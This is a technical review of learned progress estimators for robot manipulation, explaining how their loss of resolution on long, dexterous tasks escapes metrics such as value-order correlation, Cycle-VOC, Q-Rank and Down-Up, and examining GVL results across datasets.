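# Loss of resolution in learned progress estimators on long and dexterous robot tasks

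## What is a learned progress estimator, and what does loss of resolution mean?

A learned progress estimator is a model that takes camera images of a robot at work and a statement of the task, and returns a number for how much of the task is done, from 0 when nothing has begun to 1 when the task is complete. Some designs also take the positions of the robot's joints. Engineers want this number because the usual alternative, a single mark for success or failure at the end of an attempt, gives very little information about a three-minute job. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) lists the estimate's uses as a reward for reinforcement learning, a weight that makes a robot imitate the useful parts of recorded data more strongly, and a monitor that flags a stalled run.

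All of these uses need the estimate to change when the robot makes or loses progress. An estimate can be roughly right and still fail to do this on a task with eighteen steps, or on one where a slight misalignment decides the outcome.

### Progress as a function

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines progress as a function V: O × G → [0, 1], where O is the set of possible observations and G is the set of goals. Observations from the start of a task map to 0, and observations that satisfy the goal map to 1. Frame t of an expert demonstration T frames long has progress t/T, so the midpoint of a 60-second demonstration has progress 0.5.

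Reinforcement learning has an older quantity of this kind, the value function, which gives the total reward that a policy (the model controlling the robot) can expect to collect from the present moment to the end. With the right reward, the value function matches progress up to a constant shift and scale. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of −1 for every step until the robot succeeds, 0 for the final step of a success, and a large penalty for the final step of a failure. In a successful episode of T steps, the reward still to come at step t is therefore −(T − t), the negative of the number of remaining steps. Dividing by T gives t/T − 1, which is progress minus one. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains its estimator on exactly that target.

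The equality holds in fewer cases than it appears to. Amin and colleagues divide by the length of the task's longest episode rather than each episode's own length, so a 100-second success on a task whose longest run took 200 seconds starts at −0.5. More importantly, a value function averages over what a particular policy goes on to do. If the policy usually drops the last screw, the value just before that step is low, no matter how much of the work is finished. Progress, as most people use the word, depends only on the state of the work, so a half-inserted screw represents the same progress whichever policy is controlling the robot.

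### Four families of estimator

Some estimators need no training of their own. They prompt a frozen vision-language model (VLM), which other people have already trained on images and text. Ma and colleagues give the VLM the task description, the first frame of a video and the remaining frames in shuffled order, and the VLM returns a whole-number percentage for each frame. They shuffle the frames because VLMs that received them in order tended to return steadily rising percentages whatever happened in the video. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the VLM the video so far and a statement that the robot completes the task, then uses the log-probability of the answer "True" as the score. Repeating this for longer and longer stretches of video produces a curve. The curve measures confidence that the task is finished, which need not rise in proportion to the share done.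 The raw scores have no fixed 0 and 1, so the method rescales each episode by its own lowest and highest score, which requires the whole episode.

A second family of estimators learns from time order or from comparisons. These models are trained to score a later moment of a successful demonstration above an earlier one, or a better attempt above a worse one. The model receives a frame or a clip with the task description and returns a score. *ProgVLA* (2026) describes the Video-Language Critic as learning in this way to rank video snippets by their progress towards a goal stated in language, using footage from different robot bodies. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons are easier to collect than scores, but somebody still has to convert them into a number. A comparison doesn't specify how much better one moment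 or attempt is than another, so a model can learn the order perfectly and have no reason to space the steps correctly.

Other models estimate the change in progress between two images rather than the level of progress. The model in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes two images and a task description and returns a signed number, which is positive if the second image is further along. For two frames Δt apart in a demonstration of length T, starting at frame i, the training label is Δt/(T − i). Going from frame 40 to frame 70 of a 100-frame demonstration therefore counts as 30/60, or half of what remained. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) normalises forward steps the same way and divides backward steps by the distance already covered, which keeps the running total of the changes between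 0 and 1. Its model also receives images of the start and the goal, from several cameras. To get a level from such a model, the changes must be added up, and their errors accumulate, so *Robo-Dopamine* averages the running total with two other estimates, one anchored at the start and one at the goal. In *ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), annotators label stretches of video only as progressive, regressive or stagnant, without magnitudes.

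The fourth family first works out which subtask the robot is on. A subtask is one named step of a longer task ("stage" in some papers), and local progress is the share of that step already done. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, feed a short run of images and joint positions to two linked models. One returns the current subtask k, the other the local progress τ, and whole-task progress is

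P(k−1) + α(k) × τ

where α(k) is the average share of episode time that subtask k takes across the dataset, and P(k−1) is the sum of those shares for all the earlier subtasks. This ties the label to the state of the work better than elapsed time does. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, supply the list of subtasks as text and weight them equally:

(k + p) / K

where k is now the number of completed subtasks, p the local progress on the next one, and K the total. On a model airplane with nine subtasks, a robot that has finished six and is halfway through inserting a screw stands at 6.5/9, or 0.72. If it drops the screw it falls back to 6/9, or 0.67, and keeps its credit for the six.

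These two formulas define true progress differently. Suppose a job has two subtasks and the first takes 80% of the time on average. When the first subtask ends, true progress is 0.8 under the SARM formula and 0.5 under the Grana formula. Neither value is wrong, but an estimator's error depends on which convention is used, so error figures from papers with different conventions are not directly comparable, even though both scales run from 0 to 1.

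### Bias, wrong order and lost resolution

An estimator can be wrong in three distinct ways that matter here. In the seventh subtask of the airplane example, the robot inserts the screw and true progress rises from 0.67 to 0.78.

A biased estimator reports progress that is consistently too high or too low. For example, if true progress rises from 0.67 to 0.78 while the estimate rises from 0.77 to 0.88, the estimate is too high by 0.1 throughout. With this offset, a monitor that stops the robot when the estimate reaches 0.95 will stop it too early. A reward computed from differences between successive estimates is unaffected, because a constant offset cancels.

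A progress estimator gets the order wrong when its estimate falls as a screw goes in, or when it scores a loose screw above a tight one. The most common test in the field, value-order correlation, compares the order of the predictions with the order of the frames to check for this fault.

Lost resolution is harder to spot. The estimate stays at 0.72 for the whole subtask, so it is right on average and never decreases, but it is the same whether the screw has barely caught the thread or is almost fully tightened. In this report, resolution means the smallest difference in true progress that an estimator can reliably distinguish. In this example, that difference is at least as large as the whole subtask.

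We should expect this fault from well-trained models in particular. If a model's inputs do not let it distinguish two moments, it has to return the same number for both, and the average of their true values minimises squared error. The flat 0.72 is therefore the best estimate the inputs allow. Wang and colleagues describe a wider version of the problem, in which the visual history leaves several subtasks plausible and an estimator that reports the expected value can land between them, at a level that matches none of them. For example, if "two of nine done" and "six of nine done" look equally likely, the expected value is 4/9.

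One model can order frames better than another but estimate the level of progress less accurately. Chen and colleagues tested TOPReward on 33 robot datasets from the Open X-Embodiment collection. Their VLM with 32 billion parameters ordered frames slightly better than the one with 8 billion (a correlation of 0.890 against 0.874), but its mean absolute error in level was larger (0.191 against 0.163). Neither metric measures resolution. A high correlation over a whole episode can come mostly from pairs of frames that are far apart, and the mean error combines harmful blur with an offset that may be harmless.

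An estimator's resolution can be estimated from its noise if the errors are assumed to be normally distributed and independent from frame to frame. If the estimates scatter around the true progress with standard deviation σ, the difference between two estimates has standard deviation √2 × σ. For two moments to be ordered correctly 95% of the time, their true progress must differ by about 1.645 × √2 × σ, or 2.3σ. For σ = 0.05 that is 0.12, slightly more than one subtask of the airplane task. Real errors on neighbouring frames are probably correlated, which would make differences over short intervals less noisy, so this figure is only a rough guide.

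The number format of the output is a separate matter. Ma and colleagues ask for whole percentages, a step of 0.01, and Amin and colleagues divide their scale into 201 bins, a step of 0.005. Both steps are much smaller than one subtask in eighteen, which is 0.056. Some scoring scales are too coarse to show small improvements, as Wang and colleagues note, but a fine scale does not guarantee that the model can detect them.

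### Counting errors in subtasks

If a task has K equally weighted subtasks, each is worth 1/K of the whole, so multiplying an error on the 0-to-1 scale by K gives the error in subtasks. Cao and colleagues report their long-task results in this unit, using the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which squares the errors before averaging and so gives large errors more weight.

| Task | Subtasks (up to) | One subtask on the 0–1 scale | Error of 0.05, in subtasks | Error of 0.1, in subtasks |
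|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit assembly | 3 | 0.333 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Airplane, fire truck | 9 | 0.111 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Red car | 10 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Pupgo car | 18 | 0.056 | 0.90 | 1.8 |

The values in the two error columns are calculated, not measured in experiments. An error of 0.05 is small on the circuit, where it equals about a seventh of a subtask. On the eighteen-step car it equals nine-tenths of a subtask, which is enough to confuse a step that has just begun with one that is almost finished.

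Errors of this size are realistic. *ProgressVLA* (2026) reports a residual of 0.07 for a fine-tuned estimator on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, and 0.1 in real-world scenarios. If the 0.1 error carried over unchanged to an eighteen-step assembly, the estimate would typically be off by nearly two steps. But the error could shrink as the number of subtasks grows, so it would have to be measured on the longer task.

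Suppose an estimator always identifies the current subtask correctly but gives no information about progress within it, so it returns the subtask's midpoint from beginning to end. If true progress is spread evenly within each subtask, the estimator's RMSE is 1/√12 of a subtask, about 0.29, for any K. At K = 18 that is only 0.016 on the 0-to-1 scale, yet the estimator would not help a robot get a screw in. A low normalised error on a long task is therefore weak evidence of fine resolution, and an error around 0.3 subtasks is compatible with having no resolution within a subtask.

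A weakness of measuring error in subtasks is that the result depends on K, the number of subtasks, which somebody chooses. Cao and colleagues let the user supply a coarser or finer list of subtasks for the same job. Splitting each of nine steps in two doubles the error in subtasks, even though the estimates and their normalised error stay the same. A rise in subtask error between a short task and a long one may therefore reflect a worse estimator or just a longer list, and distinguishing the two requires both the subtask error and the normalised error.

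### Why suspicion falls on long and dexterous tasks

Long-horizon tasks consist of several dependent subtasks and usually last from tens of seconds to several minutes. Each step takes up a smaller share of the progress scale than in a short task. There are also more points in the task where the robot might be, and some of them look alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot picking and placing several objects, where the first and second picks look nearly identical on camera but occur at different points in the task. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested 14 models and found that VLMs struggle to estimate progress reliably from a single observation, although most can describe its contents accurately.

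Dexterous tasks add a different difficulty, since the change that decides the outcome may be tiny or out of view. The problem is worst in contact-rich tasks such as insertion, fastening or folding, where success depends on forces and touch between parts. Zhang and colleagues expect current estimators to miss precise alignment, slight object motion, unstable grasps and the first signs of a failed contact. Assembly tends to combine both difficulties, because it has many steps that each depend on parts fitting together.

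So far this is an argument from how the models are built. Chen and colleagues, introducing SARM2, state flatly that general-purpose VLM reward models are too coarse for dense step-by-step signals, but their own model is the proposed remedy, and the claim needs measurements from elsewhere. Four causes are under suspicion, and a single error figure cannot separate them:

- Sparse frames: the estimator receives too few images of a long episode to register brief events.
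- Subtask boundaries: the estimate goes wrong where one subtask ends and the next begins.
- Retries: real attempts lose progress and regain it, while much of the training data shows smooth success.
- Contact that cameras cannot see: the difference between a part that is seated and one that merely looks seated may lie in forces that leave no trace in the image.

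## What do temporal-ordering tests measure, and what do they miss?

The most common test of a progress estimator checks whether its estimates put the frames of a successful video in the right order. Ma and colleagues introduced the test in November 2024 along with their own estimator, Generative Value Learning (GVL). Their experiments with GVL already show how the test can mislead.

### How GVL produces an estimate

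GVL requires no training. It is a way of preparing a video and prompting a frozen VLM, which in the main experiments was Gemini 1.5 Pro. The steps are:

1. Take 30 frames from the episode, whatever its length.
2. Show the VLM the task description and the first frame, labelled as 0% complete.
3. Shuffle the 30 frames and show them as well, with a note that their order is random.
4. Have the VLM go through the shuffled frames one by one, writing a short description of each and then a whole-number percentage.
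5. Put the percentages back into the order of the video.

The first frame anchors the order, because shuffled frames alone may not be enough to tell which end came first. Many robot videos look just as plausible in reverse. For example, a video of a drawer opening looks like a drawer closing when played backwards.

When the VLM estimates progress for one frame, its context includes all the other frames and every percentage it has already written. To test whether this context mattered, Ma and colleagues asked about each frame separately. They used an ordering score where 1 means perfect order and 0 means no relation to the true order. On part of RT-1, a dataset of demonstrations by human operators, the average was −0.08, compared with 0.74 for GVL. The percentages given in isolation were too inconsistent to rank the frames.

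Shuffling the frames solves a separate problem, which is that the VLM tends to return steadily rising percentages when it gets the frames in order. Ma and colleagues suggest that VLMs learn from ordered video and so come to use the order itself as a cue. Writing the percentages in sequence probably makes this worse, because a model that has just written 40% can always write a slightly higher number next. Shuffling removes the shortcut because a frame's place in the prompt no longer indicates its place in the video.

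Two experiments support this account. In the first, a policy that succeeded about half the time ran 1,000 episodes on each of six simulated two-armed tasks. With shuffling, successful episodes mostly got high ordering scores and failed ones had scores across the whole range, but without it, successes and failures scored largely the same. In the second, videos of each of 13 real tasks were paired with all 13 task descriptions. With shuffling, the matching description gave the highest score on 9 of the 13 tasks, and the VLM often refused to rate mismatched pairs. Without shuffling, scores were high regardless of the description.

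Removing the shuffle raised the estimates' scores even though it made the estimates nearly useless. Ma and colleagues call these scores inflated, which they could tell only because they also had failed episodes and wrong descriptions for comparison. The test is normally run on successful videos with the right description, where the version without the shuffle scores higher than the version with it.

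### How the score is computed

The score is value-order correlation (VOC). For T frames with predicted values v₁ to v_T,

VOC = rank-correlation(argsort(v₁, …, v_T), (1, …, T))

where argsort lists the frame numbers from the lowest predicted value to the highest. If no two predictions are equal, this is Spearman's rank correlation:

VOC = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (T(T² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a frame's place in the video and its place in the predicted ranking. Suppose the progress predictions for five frames are 0, 20, 60, 40 and 100%. The third and fourth frames are swapped in the predicted ranking, so Σd² is 2 and VOC is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Predictions of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100% would give a VOC of 1, because VOC depends only on the order of the predictions.

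VOC became popular because it needs no progress labels and works on data from robots the tester has never seen. Ma and colleagues could apply it to 1,000 trajectories from 50 datasets, whereas earlier work on large-scale value models had judged the smoothness of a few curves by eye. Because VOC ignores the spacing between scores, testers can also use it to compare models whose scores have different scales.

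Published averages can depend on how the test handles equal predictions. If the sorting routine leaves ties in their original order, the argsort formula gives a perfect score of 1 to an estimator that returns the same number for every frame of an ordered video. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 35 two-armed tasks, prevents this by scoring constant predictions as 0.

When a VLM refuses to answer or ignores the required format, the GVL results show a score of −1, the same as for a perfectly reversed ranking. If 17 of 20 videos score 0.6 and the VLM refuses the other three, the average is 0.36. That looks like mediocre ordering, even though the ordering was decent whenever the VLM answered.

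A low VOC can also come from the video. Ma and colleagues interpreted low scores as a sign of hesitant behaviour or badly placed cameras. They also used VOC to detect success, with a threshold of 0.5, and classified 71% of the simulated episodes correctly. But a single low score isn't enough to tell whether the estimator or the recording is at fault.

### What a high score can hide

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that any score that rises with time agrees with the frame order. A clock would therefore pass this test perfectly. They argue that a high VOC on successful videos is evidence about ordering, and that testing whether an estimator recognises a reversal requires videos that contain one.

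VOC is also lenient about resolution, and the leniency grows with the number of subtasks. Imagine an estimator that always knows which subtask the robot is on but guesses at random within it. Let the task have K subtasks of equal length and the video N frames, so that each subtask has n = N/K frames. Randomly reordering n frames moves each by an average squared distance of (n² − 1)/6. Putting this into Spearman's formula gives an expected score of

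VOC = 1 − (n² − 1)/(N² − 1) ≈ 1 − 1/K²

The table shows the result for 30 frames, with two variations. The first uses an estimator that returns the same value for every frame in a subtask (equal predictions share their average rank). The second replaces VOC with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of frames are in the right order. All the values are calculated rather than measured in experiments.

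| Subtasks (K) | Frames per subtask | VOC, random within subtask | VOC, flat within subtask | Kendall's tau, random within subtask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.000 | 0 by convention | 0.00 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.751 | 0.867 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.890 | 0.943 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.961 | 0.980 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.991 | 0.996 | 0.93 |
| 15 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.97 |

An estimator that orders subtasks correctly but has no information about progress within them scores 0.89 on a three-step job and 0.99 on a ten-step job. With ten subtasks, even an estimator that runs every subtask backwards, so that its estimate falls as each screw goes in, would score 0.98. Spearman's formula squares the distance between a frame's true and estimated ranks, so confusing neighbouring frames barely lowers the score, and the confused frames lie closer together as the number of subtasks grows.

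Kendall's tau is stricter than VOC because it counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, however close the two frames are. The guessing estimator scores roughly 1 − 1/K on it, so tau also becomes more lenient as the number of subtasks grows, but more slowly than VOC. Chen and colleagues report both measures for TOPReward, along with Pearson's correlation, which also takes the spacing between values into account.

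VOC can also stay high when ordinary noise reduces resolution. On an eighteen-step assembly, an estimator with independent errors of standard deviation 0.05, as in the earlier example, can reliably order only moments at least about two steps apart. Its VOC on a steadily advancing demonstration would still be about 0.985.

A low VOC is therefore more informative than a high one. On a task with many subtasks, errors within subtasks can't lower VOC much, so an estimator can score 0.99 with no resolution within a subtask. A score of 0.3 points to confusion between distant parts of the episode, to refusals, or to a video whose true progress did not rise steadily.

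### Setbacks and repeated motions

VOC assumes that later frames show more progress, which is wrong whenever a robot loses progress. Cao and colleagues give an example detailed enough to calculate the size of the error. In a 37-second clip, a robot gets 88% of the way through inserting a screw and loses it after about 8 seconds. Progress on the subtask then stays at zero for 19 seconds while the robot fetches a drill, puts it back and reaches for the screw again. The second attempt succeeds.

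An estimator that reproduced this annotated curve exactly would have a VOC of about 0.17 on the clip, while a clock would score 1. If the clip were part of an otherwise smooth four-minute assembly with nine subtasks, the perfect estimator would score about 0.997 and the clock would still score 1. VOC scores the clock higher in both cases, by a wide margin on the short clip, but on the long task the difference is too small to show whether the estimator had registered the lost screw.

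Wang and colleagues also object that VOC can penalise a decrease that the model predicted correctly. They instead correlate the estimates with annotated progress rather than time. If annotated progress always rises, the result equals ordinary VOC. *HELP* (2026) uses a similar measure, with progress scored from −100 to 100. A negative score means the scene is worse than when the robot started, for instance because the robot has knocked something over. Both papers also report the mean absolute error, because a rank correlation doesn't measure how close the estimates are to the annotated values.

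Other work keeps time as the reference but limits which videos VOC is computed on. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) uses only clean successes and separately measures whether the estimate drops and rebounds around annotated retries. *ProcVLM* (2026) also limits VOC to successful episodes. For failed ones, it takes the first frame with the highest predicted progress as the estimated onset of failure and measures the distance to the annotated onset as a share of the episode. A predictor that tracks only elapsed time peaks at the last frame, so its error is small only when the failure comes near the end.

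Restricting VOC to clean successes keeps it from penalizing correct estimates, but an estimator that only tracks elapsed time still scores 1. Correlating estimates with annotated progress gives such an estimator a lower score, at least when the setbacks are large, but requires the labels that VOC was meant to avoid. Like VOC, this measure is a rank correlation over the whole episode and penalizes errors within a subtask only lightly.

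Repeated motion causes problems for VOC even when the robot has no setbacks. Ma and colleagues say that VOC suits tasks whose frames have a single natural order, and that it may not work for wiping or stirring. Suppose a robot wipes a table in five identical passes and an estimator can only detect how far along the current pass the arm is. Its VOC would be about 0.2, however accurately it measured the arm's position. If the stain visibly faded, a better estimator could use the fading to track progress across passes. If nothing visible changed, individual frames would not show which pass the robot was on, and the estimator would need information from the earlier passes.

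Liu and colleagues deliberately apply VOC to long successful episodes in which similar-looking scenes recur. Their test, Memory-VOC, lets each model use whatever history its design allows. They caution that a high Memory-VOC does not prove that the model remembers anything, because progress still rises with time in these episodes.

### Playing the video backwards

A cheap way to catch a clock is to reverse the video. Zhai and colleagues did this in 2025 with their value-reversed-order correlation (VROC). They feed the frames in reverse and check whether the estimates now fall. To combine the two scores they use

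VOC-F1 = 2 × VOC × VROC / (VOC + VROC)

which behaves sensibly when both scores are positive. It breaks down when one is negative. A VOC of 0.9 with a VROC of −0.5 gives −2.25, outside the range of any correlation. For a clock, the two scores are 1 and −1, and the formula divides by zero.

Liu and colleagues avoid this by taking a plain average. Their Cycle-VOC plays a successful episode forwards and then backwards as one continuous video. It averages the predictions' correlation with rising progress in the first half and with falling progress in the second, so a model that only tracks elapsed time gets 1 and −1, which average to 0. A model that uses history still has the forward half in its context when the reversed half plays, so it is harder for the model to pass by treating the reversed half as a separate video.

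Cycle-VOC tests whether an estimator responds to what is in the images. It is less informative about real failures, because a dropped screw does not look like an insertion in reverse. Liu and colleagues describe reversed playback as a controlled diagnostic that may show motions a robot could not physically perform. Liang and colleagues raise a related concern about training on reversed video, which teaches a model to score backward playback lower, while a real setback unfolds forwards in time. Both halves of Cycle-VOC also share ordinary VOC's resolution problem. The estimator that identifies ten subtasks correctly but guesses progress within each one would still score 0.99.

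In RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 videos of real robots, Liang and colleagues look for natural executions in which the usual signs of progress are misleading, such as when a robot moves without achieving anything, or achieves a condition and later loses it. Each test specifies which of two judgments should be higher, without fixing a target number. The team ran 27 evaluators and found that moment-by-moment scores tracked how much of the execution had elapsed more closely than they tracked the state of the task. The models therefore behave partly like a clock, which VOC on clean demonstrations could not have revealed.

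None of these tests directly penalises a curve for being flat or jittery within a subtask. Value Stability, a measure from Liu and colleagues, does. It is the product of two quantities, both based on estimates taken five times a second. The first is the net change in the estimate over the episode divided by the total size of its rises and falls, so jitter lowers it. The second is the share of time during which the estimate changes at all, so long plateaus lower it.

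For a 200-second episode with ten subtasks, the flat estimator would score about 0.01 and the guessing estimator about 0.03, but both have a VOC of 0.99 or higher. Value Stability also has a gap, because a clock scores a perfect 1. The second quantity also counts changes of any size, so a nearly flat line that rises slowly would pass. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend reading it together with VOC and Cycle-VOC.

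### Error against an annotated curve

Correlations don't show whether a progress estimate of 0.6 means the task is 60% done. Testing that requires a reference progress curve and an error measure such as RMSE. The curve is hard to produce because people find it difficult to assign a progress number to every moment of a video.

Cao and colleagues ask annotators for simpler marks: where each subtask ends, whether it succeeded, and which stretches were suboptimal (a misaligned screw that the robot still holds) or regressed (a dropped screw). A formula converts these marks into progress values. Within an uninterrupted attempt, progress rises with time, 20 times faster in normal stretches than in suboptimal ones. A regression resets progress on the current subtask to zero but doesn't affect earlier subtasks. Success brings progress on the subtask to 1.

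In a trial with 100 trajectories and 12 annotators, reviewers accepted 90% of these annotations without revision, compared with 76% when annotators gave progress numbers directly. Annotators also took 1.5 minutes per minute of video instead of 2.6. Acceptance meant that the annotation followed the protocol, so it does not measure how closely two annotators' curves would agree.

RMSE against such a curve can show that an estimator has the right level, keeps credit for finished subtasks and registers annotated losses of progress. It also penalizes an estimator that only tracks elapsed time whenever the pace is uneven or the robot has to retry. But the curve is only as fine as the spacing of the annotators' marks. Between marks in a smooth attempt, it is based on the assumption that progress rises at a constant rate to the value at the next mark. If the screw went in slowly at first and then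 quickly, the correct readings from an estimator that measured its actual depth would count as errors.

The parameters also depend on judgment. In the screw example, an attempt that ends in a drop can reach at most 0.95 of the subtask, and only if it lasts at least 9 seconds. Cao and colleagues based both values on more than 20 trials with successful insertions and deliberate failures. That basis is reasonable, but another team could justify slightly different values, which would change the reported errors.

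### Q-Rank and Down-Up

Cao and colleagues also use two tests that need no reference curve. These tests use moments that annotators have marked to check narrower claims about quality and failure.

Q-Rank tests whether an estimator scores good execution of a subtask above poor execution. Annotators mark moments of high and low quality. Q-Rank compares each high-quality moment with every low-quality moment of the same subtask in other episodes, and reports the percentage of pairs in which the high-quality moment has the strictly higher score. Random scores give 50% on average. Ties count as failures, so an estimator that gives every moment of a subtask the same score would get 0%. This makes Q-Rank one of the few tests that penalize plateaus.

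A high Q-Rank is good evidence that the score varies usefully within a subtask, but weaker evidence that the model recognises quality, because the definition does not require the two moments in a pair to be equally far into the subtask. If the high-quality moments tend to come later, an estimator could do well by tracking local progress alone. Cao and colleagues also had only 12 low-quality moments for each of their two tasks, and each appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

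Down-Up checks whether the score dips at a failure and rises again after the recovery. For each annotated failure, it compares the lowest score in the first 3 seconds after the failure begins with the last score before the failure and the score at a later high-quality moment of the same subtask. The response counts as correct if the lowest score is below the other two. An estimator whose score never decreases, such as a clock, always gets 0%.

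Random scores often pass the Down-Up test. If the 3-second window contains k scores, the test uses k + 2 scores in total, and when they are random, each is equally likely to be the lowest. The test is passed if the lowest score falls inside the window, so the chance of passing is k/(k + 2). Cao and colleagues score about one frame per second, which makes k about 3 and the chance level about 60%. The released version of RoboMeter, a general-purpose reward model, got 57.9% on their airplane task, no better than chance. Scoring five frames per second would raise the chance level to 15/17, or 88%, so Down-Up results from different frame rates aren't comparable.

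Down-Up sets no minimum size for the dip, so a fall of 0.001 counts as much as a complete reset. Falls when nothing went wrong don't count against the estimator either. Random scores can therefore pass Down-Up often. Cao and colleagues report it together with Q-Rank because random scores cannot consistently rank good execution above bad.

A test by Liu and colleagues, Trajectory Recovery Reasoning, is harder to pass by luck. It uses sets of three recordings that begin with the same kind of failure. In one the robot continues despite the failure, in another it recovers, and in the third it tries to recover and fails. A recording counts as passed only if the estimate moves in the right direction during every annotated phase. Random scores would pass about one recording in six. Somebody has to stage the matching failures, so a laboratory cannot run the test on whatever data it already has.

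The next table applies these measures to four estimators that would be of little use to a robot on a ten-step task. The values are again calculated, assuming equal subtasks, 30 frames for VOC and for each half of Cycle-VOC, a 200-second episode for Value Stability, and three scores in the Down-Up window.

| Estimator | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Value Stability | RMSE, in subtasks | Q-Rank | Down-Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
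| Clock | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | depends on the episode | depends on the episode | 0% |
| Right subtask, random within it | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 50% | 60% |
| Right subtask, flat within it | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0% | 0% |
| Random throughout | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.1 | 50% | 60% |

VOC rejects only the estimator that is random throughout. Cycle-VOC also rejects the clock, but detecting the flat and guessing estimators requires a measure that evaluates estimates within the subtask, such as Value Stability or Q-Rank. Both have an RMSE at least ten times lower than the random estimator's, and the flat one scores better than the guessing one, although a robot could not use either to determine whether a screw is going in.

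To measure resolution directly, a test would need pairs of moments with known differences in progress, and would report how often the estimator picks the more advanced moment as the difference shrinks. Among the benchmarks that Liang and colleagues list, RoboPulse looks closest to this, with 1,800 pairs from 816 tasks for comparing progress. A single accuracy over all pairs would still not show the estimator's resolution, because correct answers on pairs with large differences can offset errors on pairs with small ones.

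## Do progress estimates get worse as tasks get longer?

The main evidence that progress estimates get worse as tasks get longer is from 2024, when GVL's ordering scores were much lower on longer two-armed tasks than on short one-armed ones. Later comparisons measure the error against annotated progress, and that error does not rise steadily with task length. None of these comparisons changes length alone, so each has to be checked for other differences between its short and long tasks.

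If an estimator's error is a fixed share of the whole task, its estimates should get worse as tasks get longer. Measured in subtasks, the error should be six times larger with eighteen subtasks than with three. If the estimator instead always identifies the current subtask and errs only within it, the error in subtasks should stay the same as tasks get longer.

### The drop in GVL's ordering scores

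Ma and colleagues tested GVL on 20 videos from each dataset in the Open X-Embodiment collection, which consists mainly of simple, short tasks for one arm, with both Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o. These are the average VOC scores for six of the larger datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the recordings | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | human operators | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Dobb-E | human operators | 0.53 | – |
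| Bridge | human operators | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| QT-Opt | autonomous robots | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| DROID | human operators, many blocked or badly angled views | −0.01 | – |
| RoboNet | autonomous robots, including random motion | −0.85 | 0.24 |

The next test covered 250 household tasks on ALOHA, a two-armed robot, with two human demonstrations of each. These tasks are longer and require more dexterity than those in the collection, and include folding a dress into eighths and removing three gears from a board one after another. The median VOC was 0.12, and only a little over 60% of the scores were positive. When the prompt also contained one solved example of the task (a shuffled demonstration with its correct percentages), the median rose to 0.37 and 90% of the scores were positive.

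A loss of fine resolution can't explain the median of 0.12 on the ALOHA videos, even though the gap from 0.74 on RT-1 looks like strong evidence that length hurts. An estimator that could only identify which third of the task the robot was in would still score about 0.89. The estimator must have failed in a coarser way on the ALOHA videos, such as by confusing distant parts of the episode or refusing to answer, which counts as −1.

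The short tasks also vary far more among themselves than they differ from ALOHA. Ma and colleagues report Gemini averages for 49 datasets that range from 0.81 to −1, with 14 of them negative. Their median is about 0.35, almost the same as the ALOHA median with one example. The comparison is rough because it compares a median of averages with a median of single videos, and because refusals lower some datasets' averages. RoboNet's average rose from −0.85 to 0.24 with a different VLM, which suggests that refusals have a large effect, since Ma and colleagues say that the two VLMs differ mainly in how often they refuse or break the required format. Having two arms isn't enough to explain the drop either, since one of the two-armed datasets, from the University of Tokyo, averaged 0.80 with Gemini.

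Length alone can't easily explain why a single example tripled the median score. GVL takes 30 frames from the target video with or without an example, so the example doesn't let the VLM see any more of the long episode. It can only show what the task looks like when done correctly, how to space the percentages and how to format the answer. On a subset of 13 ALOHA tasks, even an example from a different task raised the scores, though by less than one from the same task, and the average kept rising as Ma and colleagues added up to five examples. Long tasks may need an example because they are long, but unfamiliarity was clearly part of the reason the original median was only 0.12.

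The camera also differed. The ALOHA results come from a camera looking straight down, but GVL without examples did best on average with a camera that faced the robot across the table. Ma and colleagues think this view looks more like the ordinary photographs VLMs train on.

For each of the seven ALOHA tasks with individual scores, Ma and colleagues also trained two policies on the same human demonstrations. One policy imitated every step equally. The other weighted step k by exp(τ × (v(k+1) − v(k))), where v is GVL's estimate and τ is a constant, so it imitated a step more strongly if estimated progress rose afterwards. GVL had one example of each task.

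| Task | Average VOC | Successes out of 10, equal weights | Successes out of 10, GVL weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over a banana | 0.73 | 5 | 7 |
| Fold a dress | 0.66 | 7 | 7 |
| Close a laptop | 0.59 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Put a bowl in a rack | 0.57 | 6 | 7 |
| Hand over a pen | 0.43 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Remove gears | 0.19 | 7 | 4.67 |
| Open a drawer | 0.09 | 6 | 4 |

(The fractions presumably reflect partial credit, such as one gear out of three.)

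Task length does not appear to be the main cause of low VOC across the seven tasks. Folding a dress takes much longer than opening a drawer, yet it has the second-highest VOC and the drawer has the lowest. Removing gears, another long task, also scored low. Ma and colleagues attribute the low scores for the drawer and gears to the overhead view, which does not show enough detail to tell how far they have moved.

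The policy columns give some evidence that the low scores are meaningful. GVL's weights reduced success only on the drawer and gear tasks. With ten trials per policy, a difference of two successes could easily be chance, but it would be a slightly odd coincidence for both losses to fall on the two lowest-scoring tasks. Seven tasks are too few to rule out a modest effect of length, though they do show that length isn't the dominant factor.

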